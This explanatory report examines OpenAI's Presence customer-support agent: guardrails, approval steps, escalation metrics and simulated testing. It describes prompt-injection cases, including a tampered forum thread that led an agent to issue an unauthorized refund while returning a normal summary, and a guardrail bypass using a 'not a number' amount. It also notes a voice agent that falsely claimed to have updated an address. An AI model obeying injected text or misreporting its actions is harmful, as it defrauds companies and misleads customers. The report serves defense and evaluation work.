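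OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the public documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, describes how an approval step can work. OpenAI has not said whether Presence uses the SDK. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. The application can save the state of the run until someone approves or rejects the request, and the run then continues from the same point.

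The decision may take longer than a caller will hold, so a phone agent may have to end the call and leave the refund pending. The software should then check the charge again before paying, because an employee may have refunded it in the meantime.

The SDK guide allows "a person or policy" to approve an action, so an approval step doesn't always mean that a human looks at the request. Anyone assessing human oversight in a Presence deployment would need to ask who or what approves each type of action.

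### What guardrails can check

The Agents SDK supports guardrails on what the caller says, what the agent replies and the tool calls in between. An input guardrail can stop a disallowed request, such as one to export customer records, before the main model starts processing it. An output guardrail can remove a card number from the reply. A tool guardrail checks a tool's inputs or its result, so it can reject a refund with no matching charge.

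Tool guardrails matter most for the refund because an input check covers the caller's claim but not the billing records, and an output check may run after the refund has gone through.

Checks also slow the conversation. The SDK can run an input check at the same time as the main model, which saves time but lets the model begin work before the check has finished. This is appealing on a phone call, where every check adds to the silence. When replies are spoken, the agent must either wait for the whole reply to pass an output check or start speaking before the check is complete.

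The guardrails also leave gaps when several agents share a task. The SDK's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool guardrails cover only the tools that developers attach them to. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect if they need to check every custom tool call.

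Some guardrails are themselves language models. In an example from the guide, a second model checks whether someone is using a customer-support agent for math homework. A model is suited to loosely defined questions like this one, but it can misjudge them. Ordinary code is better for checking amounts and account numbers.

When a guardrail crashes or times out, the system can either block the action (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). OpenAI's guide recommends failing closed when a review becomes unavailable during cybersecurity work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to notice, in an early version of ScopeGate, a program that checks agents' tool calls. ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for invalid results. This value never counts as greater than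 a cap, so a check that only blocks amounts above the cap doesn't catch it.

OpenAI has not disclosed where Presence enforces its guardrails or what happens when one fails. In the launch post, it says only that the guardrails "can intervene". That could mean blocking a tool call, changing a reply or transferring the case, and these actions offer very different protection.

### The confused deputy

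An agent can issue refunds that a caller can't, so a dishonest caller will try to get the agent to use its authority for them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user told it to save output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no right to change.

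AI agents can make the same mistake. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the human resources database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for other reasons and discloses the salaries.

*Proof-of-Continuity* also formally defines a confused deputy as a case where a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, and the deputy uses it because of the user's request. An ordinary refund fits this definition, because customers never have permission to issue refunds themselves. A support agent therefore needs a different test, based on whether company policy entitles this caller to this refund. The software has to check the billing records as well as the permissions to determine that.

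The problem is harder with language models than it was with the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent's decision depends on wording and probability, and that its authority may pass through several people, agents and services. The harmful request may also be buried in an email or document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority.

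Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which are common tools for building agents. All of them can limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the specific account or amount in a tool call. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any amount to anyone unless its developers added a check.

ScopeGate refuses calls that use tools not on a list, accounts outside an approved set or amounts above a cap. It also refuses payments without a unique identifier, because the identifier lets the payment system recognize a retry and avoid paying twice. In small tests run by the person who built it, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as 29 unauthorized calls from a model that adapted to its refusals. In a separate small test by the same person, it allowed all ten legitimate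 calls.

In a related test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted unauthorized actions in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. But companies often have reason to choose a cheap, fast model for a busy phone line.

Even if every tool call is correct, the agent can still reveal information in conversation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that permission checks cannot prevent all leaks if they ignore what data an agent sends and how much. The proof applies to any channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe, including a support agent's replies to a caller. To protect a customer's data, a company has to keep it away from the agent or check what the agent says.

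### Prompt injection against agents with tools

Prompt injection can come from what a caller says or from text the agent reads while helping an honest person. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a test of an agent built on GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's Agents SDK at a simulated telecom company. A user asked the agent to summarize a forum thread that an attacker had tampered with. The agent refunded a non-refundable gift-card order and then returned an ordinary summary, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

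OpenAI's newer models resist such attacks much better. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find successful injections. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cancel another customer's order, an example of a confused deputy. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

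That result comes from attacks by the same system that helped train the model, so a new attacker might do better. A low failure rate also gives less protection if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 39%. Blocking persistent callers would help, and OpenAI blocks numbers from its phone line when it believes callers have broken its terms. The company has acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

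Telling the model to ignore injected instructions may do little against repeated attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that a warning in the prompt lowered the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. The estimate is based on a very small open model, and larger models should resist better.

### Defenses in code and what they cost

Researchers have therefore built defenses that still work when the model follows the attacker's instructions. One of the best known, CaMeL, from 2025, uses two models. One writes a program based on the user's request before it reads any outside text. The other reads that text but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where data came from and can block a tool call that would misuse it.

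*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a more flexible system called ELBA. Its agent can read data and then decide what to do next, but it must act by writing short programs, and the software stops any program that would break the policy. Every model tested resisted all 105 standard attacks even without these policies, so the researchers tested the policies by forcing parts of the agent to obey the injected instructions.

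*NOMOS* uses rules drawn from a company's written policy. *LivePI* (2026) reports on a similar defense for OpenClaw, an AI agent, that adds seven custom rules to the built-in ones.

| Defense | Test | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Main published configuration | Zero for some models | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 77% |
| Progent, with automatic rules | Simulated banking | Fell from 46.5% to 5.6% | Completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5% |
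| NOMOS | Simulated banking | Fell from 46.5% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| ELBA, with Claude Opus 4.7 | Simulated Slack, with forced obedience | Fell from 42.2% to 0% | Tasks completed under attack fell from 71.2% to 47.8% |
| LivePI's rules | Attacks on an OpenClaw agent | Fell to 0% | The rules blocked 1 of 899 ordinary tool calls and sent 8 for review |

Only the Progent and NOMOS results come from the same test. Yu and colleagues ran both on 16 banking tasks, too few to show that NOMOS reduces performance less than Progent does. They also developed NOMOS, so they have an interest in the comparison. For CaMeL, they cite a performance loss of 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

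Much of the variation seems to depend on whether a legitimate task requires the agent to act on something it has just read. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS stops an attacker from substituting another account, but it also blocks the genuine payment. Such rules should block fewer of the refund agent's legitimate tasks, because the charge, the amount and the card all come from the billing system.

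CaMeL and Progent also base their limits on the user's request. That makes sense when the user owns the account and the danger comes from outside text, but on a support line the user may be the attacker. Rules based on company policy suit support lines better because they stay the same whatever the caller asks.

Yu and colleagues tested this in simulated customer service. In an airline simulation, 66.3% of the agent's attempts to change records broke the policy without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% with it. In a retail simulation, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. In both, the agents completed at least as many tasks with NOMOS as without it. NOMOS relied on tool results and the customer's own words, so an agent could not satisfy a rule just by stating that it had verified someone.

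Only 10 of the 79 rules that the language model proposed for the airline passed the checks. Enforcement can't correct a policy that is too loose. In 8 of 288 banking trials under attack, the agent sent money to the wrong payee even with NOMOS running, because the account had paid that payee before and the policy allowed it.

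## Handing a case to a person

Some of the refund agent's calls will need a person, however well its permissions and guardrails work. These calls require both escalation, the decision that the case needs a person, and handoff, the transfer of the case with the context that person needs. Either can fail on its own. The agent can correctly decide to escalate but send the caller to a queue with no staff, or it can keep a case that a team was ready to take.

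### What triggers an escalation

According to OpenAI's help article, a Presence agent can escalate when "a policy, risk, or workflow requires human judgment". OpenAI doesn't define these terms, but the refund agent might escalate for policy reasons when a caller wants the money on a different card, for risk reasons when a caller seems to be repeating answers that someone else is whispering, and for workflow reasons when the refund tool has failed twice.

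Ordinary software can detect the different card and the failed tool, so a company can enforce those triggers in code, as it does with permissions. The whispering is harder to detect because that usually requires a model. A model may also fail to escalate a case it has misunderstood. If the agent has mistaken a cancellation for a refund request, it may detect nothing wrong with what it does next.

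OpenAI's product page lists complex or higher-risk insurance claims, complex IT problems and procurement exceptions as examples of cases that go to people. An agent can't apply a word like "complex" consistently until the company using it turns the word into specific conditions. For insurance claims, these might be an injury, a loss above a certain amount or two policies that cover the same damage.

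OpenAI's list doesn't mention a customer asking for a person, although a company could make that a policy trigger. It is one of the easiest triggers to detect, but a company may be tempted to weaken it because every request it grants adds a handoff. A reasonable rule would let the agent offer to help once and then require it to transfer the call.

The help article also describes escalation as going "to a person or another support path", so what OpenAI calls an escalation may end at a web form or another automated channel. A figure for escalations is hard to interpret without knowing which of these destinations it includes.

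### What the handoff should contain

OpenAI promises "structured context for the receiving team" but has not published what that context includes. For the customer who signed up twice and paid with one card, a useful handoff might show the employee that the agent verified the caller for one account and found one charge there. It might also show that the case was handed over because a separate check reported that the same card paid for another account.

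| Item | What the employee receives | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The caller passed the check for the first account only | Authentication system |
| Request | The caller says the company charged them twice in March | Transcript |
| Findings | One $30 charge on the first account, and a card match on another | Billing system |
| Actions so far | No refund issued or pending | Record of tool calls |
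| Reason for the transfer | Possible duplicate across two accounts | The rule that triggered the escalation |
| Promises | The agent said someone would check, and did not promise a refund | Transcript |
| Decision needed | Whether the caller owns the second account and is owed $30 | The agent's summary |

Without the identity entry, the employee might repeat the whole check or, worse, assume it covered both accounts. The entry on actions matters most when the refund tool times out, because the employee needs to know whether the payment went through.

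Most of these entries should come from the company's systems, not from the agent's account of the call. A summary written by the agent repeats the agent's mistakes. It can also pass on a caller's manipulation. If a caller has convinced the agent that a manager approved the refund, that claim may reach an employee as fact. Labels that separate system records from the caller's claims and the agent's conclusions would reduce this risk. The employee should also be able to open the full transcript, but few people can read one while a caller waits.

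Least privilege also applies to the employee. Someone deciding on a $30 refund needs to see the two charges and the result of the identity check, but not everything the agent retrieved during the call.

Someone also has to be available to receive a handoff. For calls at night or during a surge, the company has to decide whether callers wait, get a call back or receive a case number, and the software has to keep the case open until an employee takes it. A customer reported in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Two OpenAI support cases, repeated escalations, but no identifiable human response*, that OpenAI had marked both cases as escalated to a specialist but no identifiable person had replied. This is one customer's account and does not concern the phone line. It does show why a company should record when an employee first opens a case, since a status of "escalated" shows only that someone or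 something decided to pass it on.

### When a person is worth the cost

A simple rule gives a starting point for setting triggers. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets the case wrong, *L* the cost of that mistake and *c* the cost of having a person handle the case. If the agent keeps the case, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The company should therefore escalate when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

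If a mistake costs $200 and a human contact costs $8, the agent should hand a case to a person when the chance of error is above 8 / 200, or 4%. This threshold falls as mistakes become more expensive. With the same $8 contact, it is about 27% for a $30 mistake and 0.4% for a $2,000 mistake, such as giving an impostor control of an account.

The rule assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If the person would get the case wrong with probability *q*, the transfer lowers the chance of an error only by the difference between the two error rates, and the threshold becomes *q* + *c* / *L*. With a 1% human error rate, the 4% threshold rises to 5%.

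Real contacts may cost more than $8. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, cites Gartner figures of $13.50 for a contact with human help and $1.84 for AI self-service. If the agent has already spent its $1.84 before it escalates, the handoff adds the full $13.50, and the threshold for a $200 mistake is 6.75%. If the company can identify the case at the start and send it straight to a person, it saves the $1.84, so the extra cost is $11.66 and the threshold is 5.8%. These are general averages, so a company would need its own figures.

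A company can easily underestimate the loss from a mistake because some of it falls on the customer. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid $30 refund, the company keeps $30. If the company counted only its own losses, it would count that mistake as no loss and almost never send a refusal to a person. To avoid this, it has to include the customer's loss in *L* or set a separate rule for refusals.

### Why the chance of error is hard to know

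The threshold applies to each case, but a company usually knows only its average error rate. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 calls and gets 2% of them wrong, which is below the 4% threshold. Those calls could be 900 easy ones with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 difficult ones with a rate of 15.5%. A company that looked only at the average might let the agent keep all of them, including the difficult calls that are above the threshold. If a mistake costs $200, a contact handled by staff costs $8 and staff make no errors, the costs would be as follows.

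| Calls sent to a person | Staff cost | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| All 1,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| All 100 difficult calls | $800 | $900 | $1,700 |
| Half of the difficult calls | $400 | $2,450 | $2,850 |

Most of the saving comes from recognizing which calls are difficult. An agent that recognizes only half of the difficult calls costs the company $1,150 more than one that recognizes them all, even though both answer questions equally well.

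Estimating the error rate within each group takes a lot of data. If reviewers find two mistakes in 100 calls of one type, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, so the company can't tell whether it is above or below a 4% threshold. Rare types of call may not reach 100 cases for months, and a new refund policy or a new model can make the earlier results out of date.

A company also collects more evidence about the cases an agent hands over than about the ones it keeps. An employee looks at each case that is handed over and may notice what went wrong, but often nobody checks the answers the agent gives in the cases it keeps. Customers who got a wrong answer may complain, call again or give up, and the ones who believed the answer don't know they have anything to complain about.

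A company could prompt the model to estimate its chance of error, but the estimate is useful only if it matches the model's actual error rate. Among cases where the model estimates a 5% chance of error, about 5% should be wrong. The company can verify this only by checking those cases, including the ones the agent resolved alone.

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an account of the support system it ran before Presence. It quoted Jay Patel, a software engineer in support automation, as saying that "we know when the model shouldn't answer", but gave no figures on how often the system recognized such cases. OpenAI's launch post for Presence says that programs called graders score the agent's work in simulations, including whether it escalated when appropriate, but OpenAI did not publish the scores.

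In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, however, Iglovikov published an email exchange from April 2026 in which OpenAI support did not acknowledge a request to escalate a case. The exchange concerned a grant program for open-source developers. OpenAI had sent an approval email offering six months of ChatGPT Pro, but the activation page listed the promotion as unavailable for the account's plan. Over four rounds of email, Iglovikov asked increasingly specific questions, such as whether OpenAI had added the benefit to the account, and support replied with descriptions of how the program generally worked. Iglovikov then asked support to escalate the case if it could not check the account. Support listed likely explanations and suggested trying the link again, but did not mention an escalation.

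Iglovikov concluded that an AI had written the replies, partly because one of them contained the words "this is automatically reviewed by our system". Those words could also refer to the review of the grant application, so a person using templates may have written some or all of the replies. The exchange took place by email three months before Presence launched, and nothing connects it to the product.

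Whoever wrote them, the replies didn't answer the question, and an error threshold could easily miss that kind of failure. They were polite and full of words like "may" and "typically", so a grader looking for false statements might have found few. Two workflow triggers would have caught the failure without any estimate of error, one for an explicit request to escalate and another for a customer who has to repeat a question.

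### What OpenAI has reported about its phone line

Nearly all the public evidence on how Presence hands over cases comes from OpenAI's own phone support line. In the launch post, OpenAI said the line resolved 75% of inbound issues without human assistance, and met or exceeded the company's quality benchmarks for frontline human support within weeks. OpenAI also said that its launch team and a Codex-powered improvement process cut handoffs to people by 15 percentage points in 10 days.

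A fall in percentage points is the difference between two percentages, while a relative fall is that difference as a share of the starting percentage. If handoffs fell from 40% of calls to 25%, that would be a fall of 15 percentage points, or a relative fall of 37.5%. OpenAI hasn't given the starting rate, and the relative fall depends heavily on it. The same 15-point drop would be a relative fall of about 17% from a starting rate of 90%, but 75% from a starting rate of 20%.

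News coverage changed some of these claims. *OpenAI Launches Presence Amid AI Agent Safety Concerns* (Roche, 2026), published in the trade publication CX Today on launch day, reported that handoffs had fallen "by 15%". From a starting rate of 40%, a 15% drop would leave 34% of calls going to people, while a drop of 15 percentage points would leave 25%. 钟 reported that the line resolved 75% of calls, where OpenAI had written "issues", and that its quality exceeded the human benchmark, where OpenAI had written "met or exceeded".

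The difference between calls and issues matters because one call can raise two issues, and one issue can take three calls. Readers would need several other details to interpret OpenAI's results:

- how many calls or issues the figures cover, and over what period
- what counts as resolved, and whether the caller, the agent or a reviewer decides
- how OpenAI counts callers who hang up or whom the agent sends to another channel
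- the handoff rates before and after the 10 days
- which quality benchmarks the line met, and how OpenAI's own staff score on them
- how often the answers in "resolved" cases were wrong

How the company counts callers who hang up could by itself change the resolution rate it reports. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, the agent resolves 600 and transfers 200, and the caller hangs up in the other 200. If the company leaves out the hang-ups, the resolution rate is 75%. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 60%. If it counts every call that never reached a person as resolved, the rate is 80%.

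OpenAI also doesn't say whether the quality benchmark is the average score of its staff or a minimum they have to meet. Comparing the agent with employees would be difficult if the agent kept the simple calls and passed on the hard ones, because the employees would be scored on harder work.

Ten days is a short period for measuring handoffs. If a billing fault brought in many unusual calls at the start and was fixed a week later, the handoff rate would fall even if the agent hadn't changed. OpenAI could rule this out by showing the rate for each type of call, or by running the old and new versions side by side.

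In August, the technology site The New Stack reported on how OpenAI was using its own support desk to win over enterprise buyers. *OpenAI Uses Own Support Desk to Pitch AI Agents to Enterprises* (2026), a summary of that report by the customer-experience consultancy Renascence, argues that a company's use of its own product is a starting point but does not replace independent proof. It advises buyers to ask for data on failures and details of escalation paths. Renascence sells advice on customer service, but the request is fair because OpenAI's published figures cover neither.

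### A phone line that cannot transfer callers

OpenAI's help page for the phone line makes the handoff figure harder to understand. A version from early September 2026, which OpenAI last updated around 29 August, says the automated channel cannot "connect you to a live agent, initiate an escalation or account review". It also cannot submit a report or request for the caller, or guarantee a follow-up. If the agent directs callers to another channel, they have to complete that process themselves.

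OpenAI updated the page again in mid-September, in October and in early December, and kept this wording each time, so it is unlikely to be outdated text that nobody noticed. The wording was in place about five weeks after the launch, but it is unclear whether it already applied on 22 July, when OpenAI announced the fall in handoffs.

One change to the page does affect access to people. Until at least 23 November, OpenAI used the page to tell callers whose numbers it had blocked to submit a request through the help widget if they thought the block was a mistake. The early December version no longer includes that instruction, though blocked callers can still open a support chat.

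The help page and the launch post are compatible under several readings:

- OpenAI may have had a live transfer in July and removed it by late August. The figures in the launch post would then describe a service that callers no longer get.
- OpenAI may count it as a handoff when the agent sends a caller to a channel where people work. This would fit the help article's phrase "another support path", but many readers would not call it a handoff to a person.
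- The help page may set out what ordinary callers can rely on, while some calls still reach staff by a route that OpenAI doesn't advertise.

OpenAI's descriptions of Presence don't show which of these is right. A July version of the help page and OpenAI's definition of a handoff would help.

The two sources also differ on what the phone agent does. The help page says the line is for "routine questions", including account support and general troubleshooting. The launch post says the agent verifies callers, uses account context and takes approved actions, but does not specify which actions. TechRadar's *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build and get better* reported that it takes actions "across billing and refunds". OpenAI's 2025 account mentions refunds and invoices among the actions of its earlier support system.

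Under the process described on OpenAI's help pages, a caller who needs a person has to end the call, go to the help website and open a chat. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a virtual assistant answers the chat first, and a human agent may join if it can't resolve the problem. People with compromised accounts have to take this route too, although they have an urgent reason to want a person.

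The context of the call probably doesn't follow the customer. OpenAI says it separates phone conversations from the caller's number and can't retrieve them for callers who ask for their data. If support staff can't find the call either, the customer has to explain the problem again. That would fall well short of the "structured context" that OpenAI offers to companies that buy Presence.

The help page also raises a question about which issues the 75% figure counts as resolved. Suppose someone calls about a hacked account and the agent correctly tells them to open a chat. OpenAI could count the issue as resolved because the agent gave the right answer without human help, even though the caller's account is still hacked.

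### How fewer handoffs can hide missed escalations

A lower handoff rate can mean that the agent now solves more problems or that it no longer passes on cases that need a person. The table below separates these possibilities.

| | The case reaches a person | The case does not reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is needed** | Correct escalation | Missed escalation: the customer gets a wrong answer, a wrongful refusal or no answer |
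| **No person is needed** | Unnecessary handoff: the company pays for staff time and the customer may wait | The agent resolves the case correctly |

The handoff rate combines the two cells in the left-hand column, and the share of cases handled without a person combines the two in the right-hand column. That share therefore counts a missed escalation the same way as a correct answer.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls, of which 200 need a person. At first, 400 calls reach a person. After an update, 250 do, so the share falls 15 percentage points, from 40% to 25%. The last two rows show a good update and a bad one that both produce this drop. The cost column uses $8 for each handoff and $200 for each missed escalation.

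| | Correct escalations | Missed escalations | Unnecessary handoffs | Total handoffs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 190 | 10 | 210 | 400 | $5,200 |
| After a good update | 190 | 10 | 60 | 250 | $4,000 |
| After a bad update | 60 | 140 | 190 | 250 | $30,000 |

In both cases, the company could report that its agent now handles 75% of calls without a person, and a manager who saw only the staff costs would see them fall from $3,200 to $2,000. Most of the extra cost of the bad update would either appear later, as complaints, repeat calls and departing customers, or fall on the customers themselves.

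If a phone line can't transfer callers, its left-hand column is empty. Every case that needs a person is missed during the call, and the outcome depends on whether the caller follows the agent's directions to another channel. Removing live transfers would bring a company's handoff rate to zero without improving the agent's answers. To see the effect, the company would have to track how many redirected callers reached a person and how many gave up.

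Companies can detect missed escalations with fairly little work by having people review a random sample of the calls that the agent kept. In the example, the agent keeps 750 calls after each update. A sample of 100 would contain about one missed escalation after the good update and about 19 after the bad one, a difference that reviewers would be very unlikely to overlook. The sample has to be random because reviewing only complaints would leave out customers who never complained.

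Even a low rate of missed escalations can affect many requests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it handled millions of support requests a year across all its channels. If 1% of requests needed a person but did not reach one, there would be 10,000 missed escalations for every million requests.

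## Testing the limits in simulation

Teams that review finished calls find a missed escalation only after it has affected a customer. They can find some of these mistakes earlier with simulated tests, in which software plays the caller and no real money moves. OpenAI says teams can test a Presence agent on common requests, edge cases and higher-risk scenarios before it reaches users. It has published no pass thresholds or test results for Presence, so the public evidence on how much such tests reveal comes from other customer-service agents.

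### How a simulated test works

The agent works in a copy of the company's systems that contains invented records. *CAST* (2026) describes one widely used copy, the online shop in the τ-bench benchmark. The shop has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change records. The agent calls the tools as it would in production, but a refund changes only the test database.

The simplest simulated customer is a script with fixed lines, but its replies stop making sense once the agent asks something the script's author didn't expect. Most recent benchmarks therefore use a second language model to play the customer, with instructions that the agent can't see. In a test of the refund agent, these instructions might be: "The company charged you $30 twice in March. You want the money back, but you don't remember the dates."

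*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Fixed rules control what the customer does at important moments, and a model generates the rest. In one example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer then says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

Graders then score the conversation. Some are code that compares the final database with the correct one, and others are language models that read the transcript. OpenAI says its graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used tools correctly and escalated when appropriate. It doesn't say which of these checks use a model. The refund agent could have one test for each of these four checks.

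| What the grader checks | Simulated situation | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | The records show two matching $30 charges for March | One $30 refund to the card that paid, and a case note |
| Policy followed | The caller insists on a duplicate, but the charges are for March and April | No refund, and an explanation of the two charges |
| Tools used correctly | The refund tool pays the customer but times out before confirming | The agent checks the charge before trying again, and the customer gets one refund |
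| Escalation when appropriate | The charges match, but the caller wants the money on a different card | No refund, and a transfer to a person with the reason |

The policy and escalation tests should both end without a refund, so a grader that checked only for refunds in the database would also pass an agent that hung up on the caller. The grader must also check for the explanation or the transfer. An agent that refused every request would still pass the policy test, so each refusal test needs to be paired with a test in which a very similar request is valid.

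### Why one success is weak evidence

A language model can handle the same request differently each time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding in eight independent runs. Eight straight successes are fairly weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 31% of the time would still succeed in all eight about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a team would need about 300 runs without a failure.

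Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all *k* independent runs. If a team runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight runs has a pass^4 of 35 / 70, or 50%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 in the retail shop was below 25%.

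Repeated runs also distinguish two kinds of failure that produce the same average. One agent might fail each task 5% of the time, while another always fails one task in 20 and never fails the rest. Both pass 95% of runs on average, but pass^8 is about 66% for the first and 95% for the second. The second agent is easier to deploy safely because the company can send the tasks that always fail to a person.

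On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* for in-car assistants, which model looks better can depend on the measure. GPT-5.2 averaged 68% on single runs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 67%, but over three runs in a row Claude Opus 4.6 led by 58% to 53%.

A useful success criterion for a deployment would state the number of runs as well as the pass rate, and set different rates for different kinds of mistakes. A company might accept clumsy explanations in 5% of runs but reject an agent that refunded money to the wrong account even once.

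### How recent agents score

τ-bench has several successors, most of them from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. τ²-Bench, from 2025, added a telecom company whose customers have to carry out some steps themselves, such as changing a phone's settings. Success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything alone, as *DuplexWorld* (2026) recounts. An IT help desk, one of the jobs OpenAI suggests for Presence, often has to guide people in this way.

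Shi, Zytek and colleagues added a simulated bank with 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. The agent has to search the documents for the relevant policy and some of its tools, and a task needs 9.5 tool calls on average. When they published the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single run, and none completed more than 13.4% on four runs in a row. Giving agents the right documents raised the best single-run score only to 39.7%, so applying the policies accounted for much of the difficulty.

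Scores have since doubled. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max is first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. The leaderboard may not include the newest models, because the company replaced this benchmark in its main index in September. The replacement, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 business tasks and counts only the objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July, 48.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

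Voice adds problems that text doesn't have. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks in simulated phone calls. A text agent using GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions, where callers had various accents, interrupted, coughed and spoke over background noise on a poor line. Identity checks were the main obstacle, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. One agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any tool.

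Newer voice models do much better. The table uses Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* to compare scores on τ-Voice 2.0, which has simulated callers, with success rates in a separate test with live participants.

| Voice model | Simulated callers (τ-Voice 2.0) | Live participants (Speech Agent Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0% | 90.8% |
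| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 45.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 94.6% |

Most of the improvement since March probably comes from better models rather than an easier test, because GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35% in the original realistic conditions and 38.8% on the new version. The simulated scores are averages of three trials, according to the leaderboard's Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, so they don't show how often a model succeeds three times in a row. GPT-Live-1 also had extra instructions and a slightly different simulated caller.

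The two columns come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't mean that real people are easier to serve. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a live test of 15 scenarios that need tools, such as ordering takeout. The test excludes conversations in which participants departed from their instructions. Gemini 3.8 Live does well on the live scenarios but fails most of the simulated support calls. A voice model's general score therefore gives a company little idea of how its own refund agent will perform.

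Language can matter as much as the model. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls in six languages for *τ-Multilingual*. Scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of English, but Korean scored 14.7 points lower than English and Mandarin 8.4 points lower. Many of the losses came from identity checks, where agents often entered the family name as the given name. The Spanish result is mildly encouraging for BBVA's plans in Mexico. The study did not cover Japanese, the language SoftBank is testing.

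### How often graders agree with people

Code that compares databases gives the same answer every time, but its answer is only as good as the result the test's author marked as correct. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the revised τ-bench still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks with more than one defensible result.

Model graders can judge things that a database doesn't record, such as whether an explanation was clear, but someone has to compare their judgments with people's first. τ-Multilingual did this using an F1 score, which falls when a grader misses faults or reports false ones, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Graders had to exceed 80% on F1 and 0.60 on kappa before their results counted. F1 was 97.7% for incorrect tool use and 89.4% for natural phrasing, but only 81.4% for natural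 phrasing in Hindi, where kappa was 0.634.

These results are good, but none of them concerns policy or escalation, which depend more on judgment. People don't always agree on such questions either. Two reviewers who independently labeled what had gone wrong in failed τ-Voice calls agreed on 84% of the calls.

Even a fairly accurate grader can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose an agent misses an escalation in 20 of 1,000 simulated calls, and the grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other calls. It would flag 18 real failures and 49 good calls. The reported failure rate would be 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. A person would have to read the flagged calls to tell which were real failures.

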